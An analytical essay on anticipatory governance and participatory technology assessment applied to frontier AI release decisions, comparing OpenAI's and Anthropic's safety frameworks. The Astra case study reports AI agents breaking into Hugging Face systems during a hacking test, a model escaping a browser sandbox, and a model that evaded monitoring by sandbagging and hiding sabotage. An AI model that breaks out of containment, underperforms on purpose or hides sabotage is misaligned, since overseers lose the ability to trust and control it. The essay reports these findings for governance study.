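# Anticipatory governance and frontier AI: what participatory technology assessment can add to company release decisions

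## Where anticipatory governance comes from and what it claims

Anticipatory governance is an approach to steering new technologies before they become too entrenched to change. Social scientists in the United States developed it in the 2000s around nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales of roughly one to 100 nanometres. Researchers and policy bodies have since applied the term to artificial intelligence. Guston's *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) defines the approach as a society-wide capacity to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University build that capacity from foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working out several plausible futures to deliberate about. Engagement is a two-way exchange with the public about a technology and its aims. Integration is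 close, continuing work between technical staff and social scientists or humanists while technical decisions are still open.

"Governance" here covers more than government. Guston places it between two extremes that tend to dominate arguments about new technology: "doing", in which society adapts to whatever industry produces, and "banning", in which it imposes a moratorium. Governance includes licences, liability rules, treaties, standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct and public protest. Guston also counts the laboratory as a place where governance happens, which allows the idea to apply to companies.

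### The Collingridge dilemma

The words "still possible" point to a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The slowness has a political cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and that the groups that come to depend on it then obstruct the controls that experience has shown to be desirable.

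Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, rejects both better forecasting and waiting as solutions, because nobody can predict the outcomes of technological change with any accuracy, and waiting lets early choices close off better alternatives. Selin also objects that a small group of people, often with similar interests, makes most decisions about technology, and so considers too few options. On this view, the group could choose badly even with perfect information.

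Genus and Stirling argue that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they use his remedies. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people can find an error and undo it at tolerable cost. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on one. A system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants tied to specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Most of the later literature has addressed the shortage of early knowledge and neglected the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. That difficulty matters for AI because a company that begins with limited access to a model keeps an option that it would give up by opening the model to everyone at once.

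### From Toffler to a research centre in Arizona

Guston suggests that the term "anticipatory governance" may be related to "anticipatory democracy", a phrase the futurist Alvin Toffler used in *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler thought that rapid technological change was alienating people on a large scale, and that the cure was to involve many more of them in governing it. Guston finds no significant use of "anticipatory governance" before 2001 and describes his own meaning as close to Toffler's. The idea of integrating social science with natural science is older. In 1945 Detlev Bronk, later president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Congress that social scientists should work "hand-in-hand" with natural scientists to prevent some problems from arising.

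The US Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) funded and required research on the societal, ethical and environmental concerns that nanotechnology raises. It required that this research be integrated with technical work "insofar as possible", and it called for regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences. The concerns it listed included nanotechnology's possible use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

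*Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) finds an unresolved tension in the law between developing nanotechnology fast and developing it with regard for society. US federal funding for the field had grown from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, in what officials and business leaders described as an international race. Policymakers also remembered nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where public opposition had hurt those industries. Some of the law's backers wanted public engagement because it would protect a market. A Commerce Department undersecretary, for example, urged early attention to ethical issues "as a business proposition".

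The statute requires the council overseeing the programme to consider the public's suggestions. The council's annual report to Congress must analyse how far the programme has incorporated the recommendations of an advisory panel drawn mainly from universities and industry, but for the public discussions it need only state the spending. The report therefore does not have to show uptake, the traceable effect of public input on a decision. This gap recurs in the later history of public participation.

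In 2004, the US National Science Foundation asked for proposals for a "Center for Nanotechnology in Society". It had planned to give one centre about $13 million but instead funded two, awarding $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. On the smaller budget, the Arizona centre dropped two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety. The two centres received roughly $25 million in total over ten years, according to *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, a later essay on anticipating emerging technologies.

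### The three capacities

The Arizona group set out its programme in a handbook chapter by Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*. Selin quotes its stated goal to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues presented by emerging technologies".

For foresight, the centre ran a project called NanoFutures, whose writers produced short "scenes" describing products that did not yet exist. One described a device that tracks a person's protein levels to catch disease before symptoms appear. The writers imitated technical sales literature and left out social consequences so that readers would raise their own concerns. Scientists checked each scene for technical errors before it went out for discussion.

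Engagement ranged from a national citizens' forum in 2008 to a monthly science café in downtown Phoenix, which drew 40 to 50 people on average. The centre changed the usual café format by pairing a natural scientist or engineer with a social scientist or humanist, who talked with each other first and then with the audience. Guston argues that in the best engagement, information travels both ways and each side comes to understand the other's values and goals, which a lecture followed by questions would not achieve.

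For integration, the centre's staff and students went into laboratories, including doctoral students trained to work alongside scientists. In one teaching project, a team joined a laboratory group's ordinary meetings five times over a semester to talk about ethics. They came to focus on the treatment of the group's research animals, most of which were primates. Guston reports that, in preliminary evaluations, such sessions shifted laboratory members' discussion and outlook. This result is modest and gives little indication of whether research decisions changed.

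### Why the three belong together

Barben and colleagues hold that nobody can build these capacities one at a time, and they call combining them "ensemble-ization". As Guston explains the argument, each activity depends on the others. Foresight needs natural and social scientists who can work closely together in scenario workshops, and integration builds that habit. Engagement needs the scenarios that foresight produces, because citizens cannot deliberate about a future nobody has described. Integration needs the public values that engagement gathers, so that social scientists bring more than their own opinions into the laboratory.

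Guston says the centre's experience supports this, and offers two projects as evidence. One combined research on nanotechnology and the brain with scenarios, studies of public values and partnerships with scientists. In the other, two researchers and a graduate class worked with the Phoenix planning department on the city's long-term plan, developing scenarios and holding neighbourhood discussions. The projects show that the capacities can be combined, but they don't show how much each one loses without the others, because neither project compared the combination with a single capacity used alone.

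Later users of anticipatory governance have often adopted only part of it. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) observe that applications to a number of other emerging technologies supplied the engagement component as a one-off exercise and did not build a whole system of governance. Cost is one likely reason. Guston concedes that the full ensemble needs large, long-term funding, and in 2010 the NSF programme that paid for the centre was already due to end.

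### Anticipation without prediction

For Guston, to anticipate is to build up an ability in advance. He rejects the everyday sense, to expect, and draws on the word's Latin roots, *ante* (beforehand) and *capere* (to take into possession), the second of which is also the root of "capacity". Foresight therefore produces several plausible futures for people to debate rather than a single forecast to pursue. *Researching the future*, which applies the approach to human genome editing, likewise treats scenarios as descriptions of what might happen, whether or not anyone wants it.

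Scenarios, unlike forecasts, don't predict what will happen, so their makers judge them by whether they are technically credible and start a useful argument, rather than by whether they come true. Credibility was the harder test to define. The Arizona researchers found that the concept of plausibility, which their method relied on, was under-developed, and they began a separate project to study it. Guston suggests that plausibility might complement or even replace probability in judging visions of the future.

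The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that this escapes the problem. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he criticizes the seemingly obvious step from needing to be prepared to demanding knowledge of what emerging technologies may bring. Genus and Stirling conclude from his argument that responsible innovators should look for alternative scenarios and technical options and give up on comprehensive knowledge of the future. Urueña (2022) replies that Nordmann's critique lumps different practices together, and distinguishes four modes of anticipation. Much of the Arizona work already fits what Genus and Stirling recommend. Nordmann's objection still has some force against the NanoFutures scenes, though, because readers can easily mistake a story for a forecast when scientists have checked it.

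### The OECD's version

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also uses the term "anticipatory governance", but for a more state-centred approach. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the OECD's framework to AI under five headings: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence includes scenarios, but also a monitor that tracks AI incidents as they occur. Agile regulation includes "sandboxes", controlled settings in which firms can try out products under a regulator's supervision. The examples of stakeholder engagement range from blogs and social media updates to public consultations and standing bodies such as the OECD's own working party on AI governance.

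*Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, which compares the UK, the Netherlands, Finland and Korea, describes a strand of public administration that treats foresight as a tool for governments coping with accelerating change. The OECD framework resembles this strand, so a government can practise anticipatory governance in the OECD's sense without any social scientist working in a laboratory. The Arizona version puts far more weight on changing how technical people work, and so bears more directly on decisions inside a company. In practice the two meanings are mixed. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance that uses structured rounds of questions, starts from Guston's definition and then treats the EU's AI Act as an attempt to put anticipatory principles into law.

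### Participatory technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's broad implications for society, usually by experts and for a legislature. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the United States led the practice from 1972 to 1995, when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment. European countries set up their own agencies and brought citizens into the work. The Danish Board of Technology began experimenting with consensus conferences in the late 1980s.

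Participatory technology assessment (pTA) came from these experiments. It is a structured process in which briefed lay people deliberate on a technology and report their judgements to decision-makers. In *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021) classify consensus conferences, citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies as pTA. Their US network, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology, formed in 2010 to put several frameworks, including anticipatory governance, into practice.

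pTA is thus one method of engagement. A science café is engagement too, but the audience there receives no systematic briefing and sends no verdict to anybody. The choice of participants also sets pTA apart from ordinary consultation. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish experts, who study or build the technology, from stakeholders, such as firms and advocacy groups, who already have formal ways to press their views. Citizens, in their sense, are members of the public with no formal stake in the issue, whatever their legal nationality. A company that consults academics and campaign groups has heard from experts and stakeholders, and may have heard from no citizens at all.

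### From public grants to company decisions

Anticipatory governance developed around publicly funded research. The 2003 nanotechnology Act governs a federal programme, and a funder can require grant recipients to consider the social effects of their work. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, does not need such a grant to build a model. It decides for itself whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to release the model. Developers have published safety frameworks to guide these release decisions, but the Act does not require them to admit a social scientist or convene a panel.

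Guston acknowledged that the Arizona centre researched and demonstrated the capacities but did not fully put them into operation. He wrote that it had shown a national citizens' forum was possible, but asked who would run one to influence policy directly. He thought the approach would also need incentives for institutions to change. His model was the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which gave universities a financial reason to commercialise their research. He named no equivalent incentive for a laboratory to invite outsiders into its decisions.

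The centre did seek industry's views. Davies (2011), in *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance*, reports on a May 2011 workshop where a representative of a semiconductor research consortium, after a spot check with colleagues, said that companies already did much of this work intuitively. Participants could not establish how far that was true, or whether integration could scale up to a whole company. They also doubted that researchers would easily gain access to firms under time pressure. Access had been difficult even on campus, where Selin found that mass mailings and hand delivery did not recruit enough scientists to check the NanoFutures scenes, and that personal contacts "mattered a great deal".

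In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston answers critics who say that working so close to scientists makes anticipatory governance complicit in their hubris. This criticism would be stronger if a company employed the social scientists and chose the questions put to the public. But Kaplan and colleagues cite critics who blamed the "impotence" of the Human Genome Project's ethics programmes on their separation from research decisions. For frontier AI, the question is whether foresight, engagement and integration can influence a release decision that a private company controls while remaining independent enough to challenge it.

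## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

Frontier developers make release decisions under safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

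AI companies all follow much the same procedure to decide whether to release a model. They choose which risks to assess, work out how the model could cause each one, test the model, add safeguards and judge the risk that remains. Senior executives then approve or refuse the release, and the company publishes some of its reasoning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists features that the companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting development and intentions to test a model's full abilities, but notes that each policy still reflects a distinct approach.

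### Which risks count

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies its strictest controls to "tracked categories" of capability. OpenAI puts a capability on this list if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
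- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could stop it.

Three capabilities currently meet all of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but fail one of the criteria. This list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

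OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold than its Preparedness Framework. It counts risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The lower threshold comes with the legal requirements and doesn't replace the higher one.

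Anthropic defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and does not put a number on them. Its policy describes four capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that automates research and development. The fourth concerns misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in positions where it could carry out sabotage. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic can assess threats beyond the four.

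### What the filters leave out

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, with a top risk level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. The 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit its criteria for severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that the need for a wider response does not excuse the company from making its own. He also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model, which generated a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

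Manipulation returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, but without the tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities that the other three risks have. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because a campaign's effect depends on who runs it and who reads it, and a laboratory test captures neither. But relying on monitoring also means that evidence about manipulation mostly arrives after people have begun to use the model. OpenAI's exclusion of manipulation was a choice, since Google DeepMind faced the same scientific difficulties and, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which its framework sets critical levels.

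Slower harms are also unlikely to qualify. Large-scale job loss, emotional dependence on chatbots and declining trust in news would develop over years, and governments could respond along the way, so none is obviously instantaneous or irremediable. A harm spread thinly over millions of conversations would also fail the test of 50 deaths in one incident, however large the total.

OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The measurability criterion is also practical, since a company can't attach a safeguard to a threshold that nobody knows how to test. But it keeps harms that nobody can measure yet off the main list, and Collingridge's dilemma begins with that kind of ignorance. The research categories reduce this problem by allowing OpenAI to develop tests, but only for harms it already regards as potentially severe.

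Other policies cover some of what is missing. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also investigates influence operations and supports laws on labelling the origin of AI content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence. It also covers users under 18, with tests on eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance. Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Under the Preparedness Framework, a bad result in a tracked category blocks deployment until safeguards are sufficient, but the framework has no equivalent rule for emotional reliance.

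### From threat model to test

For each tracked category, OpenAI writes a threat model, a specific account of how a model could lead to serious harm, and uses it to set two thresholds. A "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. A "Critical" capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at either threshold, and also during development at Critical.

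OpenAI then tries to find out how much help a determined attacker could get from the model. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. They start with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" can follow, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

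The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for more evidence. The scores alone do not determine its conclusion, because the group also weighs how reliable the tests were.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In a February 2026 update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research and development, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The threshold has since changed, and it can now be met if Anthropic expects AI-driven progress to double,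 even if it has not yet observed the doubling.

Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. A release triggers a separate analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public.

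### Safeguards and the risk that remains

For each known route to harm by malicious users, OpenAI's safeguards have to support at least one of three claims. The first is that users cannot extract the dangerous ability, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). The second is that monitoring would catch misuse before the harm grew too large, and the third is that only trustworthy people have access. For harm a model might cause by itself, OpenAI can argue, for example, that the model lacks the ability to act alone or that human and automated oversight would stop it. Anthropic takes a similar approach to chemical and biological misuse, combining classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks.

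None of these measures removes a risk completely, so someone must decide whether the risk that remains, called residual risk, is small enough. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework requires residual risk to be within "acceptable" levels. To judge this, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and adds a safety margin. It also records why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that justification. Neither document specifies what probability of disaster would be too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

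An engineer can estimate how often a classifier misses a dangerous request. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on how much weight the company gives the people who might die, the users who would benefit, and its own business. Technical expertise helps describe this trade-off, but it doesn't give anyone special authority to settle it.

Anthropic is more open about how it weighs benefits against risks. Its Risk Reports must include a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether its models' benefits to the world justify the risks, and why. Readers can then dispute that judgment as well as the test results. But the policy sets no method for comparing, say, faster medical research with a small added chance of a pandemic. It also has no rule on whose view of the benefits counts, even though people who never use the models bear part of the risk.

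Competitors' behaviour can also affect the decision at this point. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a company can argue that its own restraint now prevents less harm. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards for this reason, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

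Anthropic built its 2026 rewrite around a similar concern. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It therefore separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay under certain conditions, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

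The argument about competitors has merit, because a unilateral pause can fail to reduce total risk, but every developer can use it at once. Each may correctly find that it adds only a little to the existing danger, while together they make the danger much larger. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small.

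### Who decides and who may object

The two companies whose rules are set out most fully give the final decision to very few people.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal specialists, who draft the Risk Report and gather comments from colleagues | The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
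| What the board does | Receives the decision; must approve it, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Oversees the process through a safety committee and may reverse a decision |
| How staff can object | Anonymous or named reports of noncompliance, with a choice of recipient | Reports under a company policy on raising concerns |
| When outside experts must take part | When a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the Trust asks | When OpenAI judges that a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available |

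OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without it. Under OpenAI's framework, the group cannot "filibuster", and company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, so one person both helps make the rules and applies them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's board, provides a check. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. Its September 2025 version allows the general release of a model that has reached a critical level once the "appropriate corporate governance function" finds the case for its safety adequate.

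Employees are better placed to object than outsiders. Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, all of these staff were to receive the complete report, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

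Anthropic has strict independence rules for outside reviewers. A reviewer must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved must have no close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers see almost the whole report and can publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review itself.

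Reviewers' comments on Anthropic's report may come too late to influence the decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust see the report, but does not yet require this. Unless the Trust requests a review, Anthropic has to hold one only if the model is past the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met that threshold on the basis of expected progress.

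OpenAI uses outside testers widely, though mostly by choice. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it "may" seek their input. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI says it has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested abilities including deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. These results supplement the company's own tests. OpenAI expanded this work in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement provides a secure on-site environment and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

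Assessment can also take place separately from any one release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. The developers had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed, so they kept some control over what the public learned.

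All of these outsiders are specialists in AI or in a particular danger. The Frontier Governance Framework also mentions "other stakeholders", but neither company's documents give a role to citizens in Kaplan and colleagues' sense of people with no formal stake in the issue. Outside scrutiny of the companies has the same gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition criticises how companies assign authority over safety decisions, but none of its 37 indicators measures public participation.

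### The Astra decision

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first had to apply its framework to a model at the Critical level. This followed a security incident in which AI agents, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

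On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction alone. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work on it that did not meet the new controls, and began to monitor all use of Astra as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

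OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, it let compliant work continue while it defined the stronger controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the missing standard, but outsiders had no earlier text to check them against.

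OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave more detail. Automated detectors now monitored the model's internal activity and passed suspicious cases to more powerful systems. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards from research to release, but as of early December the April 2025 framework appears to be the latest public version.

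By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

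In the same post, OpenAI judged that safeguards now sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted tempting targets in a simulated test environment to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, and refusal is only one layer of protection. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release, and it was still running a new round of adversarial testing when it announced its conclusion.

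OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. The public could use it, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme for defenders was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. Staged access preserves some of the reversibility Collingridge wanted. It also places a burden on those outside the programme, such as a hospital or a small software firm, which may face AI-assisted attacks without the best AI-assisted defence.

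OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed an important weakness on the day Astra was released. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to detect misconduct, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Six days later, OpenAI amended the system card to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

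OpenAI thus told the public a good deal about the model, including unflattering findings, but less about the decision to release it. In its posts between August 7 and September 3, the company did not say who gave final approval, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone dissented, or how it weighed the benefits of a general release against those of a longer delay. Without this information, readers cannot tell how close the decision was, although they can check whether the process had the right steps.

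### Why companies keep room to change course

Both companies defend flexibility on practical grounds. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and lengthened the interval to six months in 2024. It also found that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that specific testing methods could soon become outdated. Later versions of its policy replaced lists of required controls for future models with a requirement to argue that the risks are under control. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its first year under the policy, when it failed to follow its own rules to the letter in several small ways, including finishing one round of tests three days late.

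OpenAI says new training methods let it improve models more often, so it needs tests that it can run quickly, with slower studies to check them. The Astra case partly supports the argument for discretion. OpenAI acted on a suspicion within a day, and a rule requiring proof before any response would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

A company that can strengthen a rule overnight can also weaken one that is about to become expensive to follow. Anthropic's policy contains some protection against this. The board must approve changes, the company publishes each new version with a record of what it changed, and it promises to avoid lowering its safety goals merely because it cannot meet them. These measures make any weakening of the policy visible but do not prevent it. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and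 July 2026. A citizens' panel that began studying the policy in January 2026 would have seen Anthropic completely rewrite it by the end of February.

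## Foresight: scenarios, forecasts and threat models

A safety framework depends on a view of the future, because a company has to choose which dangers to test for before any model poses them. To form that view, frontier developers mainly use threat models and occasionally forecasts, while anticipatory governance relies on scenarios. These methods are suited to different questions, and being good at one doesn't make up for neglecting another.

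| | Scenarios | Probability forecasts | Threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could plausibly happen, and would people want it? | How likely is a defined event by a given date? | How could a person or a model cause a particular harm? |
| Result | Several stories to deliberate about | A number that can be checked later | A chain of steps, with tests and safeguards for some of them |
| Standard | Credibility, and the quality of the argument that follows | Accuracy over many forecasts | Coverage of the real routes to harm |
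| Weakness | A vivid story can seem likelier than it is | Nobody can forecast an event they have not thought to define | Slow harms with no single cause rarely fit |

A forecasting question has to be precise enough to settle later. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A good score on one question could be luck, so forecasters need a record over many questions. Such a record is hard to build for major model releases because they are few and differ widely.

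Threat models are more concrete. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but lacks one of the world's few top specialists, who might number in the hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist, from designing the agent to releasing it, and cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

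In principle, the chance that such an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier steps. If an attack has three steps with a 50 percent chance each, its overall chance is 12.5 percent, and a safeguard that halves the chance at any one step halves the total. In practice, nobody has good figures for attacks this rare, and a team that fails at one step may try another route.

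Companies also have to guess how soon a model might reach a threshold. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer in its tests to allow for this uncertainty. In 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect results, because the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to know how large a buffer should be. Anthropic must now explain in its Risk Reports how it chooses which threat models to assess. Readers can therefore challenge the choice, but only after Anthropic's own experts have made it.

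### A scenario workshop, step by step

Guston's centre in Arizona ran three formal scenario workshops. One helped an energy research group prepare for a competition to turn sunlight into liquid fuel, and another examined the future of anticipatory governance. The third involved a laboratory developing a table-top device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared.

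Guston reports the outcome of that workshop but not its procedure. Scenario workshops often follow the steps below, illustrated here with questions that such a device might raise:

1. Participants agree on a decision and a period. The laboratory might ask which diseases its device should detect if people are to use it in 15 years' time.
2. They list the forces that could affect the answer, such as the price of the sensor, privacy law, insurers' rules and doctors' willingness to treat people who feel well.
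3. They pick two forces that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. These might be whether people use the device at home or in a clinic, and whether treatments exist for what it finds.
4. They combine the two to get four futures, and write a short story about each. In one story, somebody alone at home learns of a disease that no doctor can treat.
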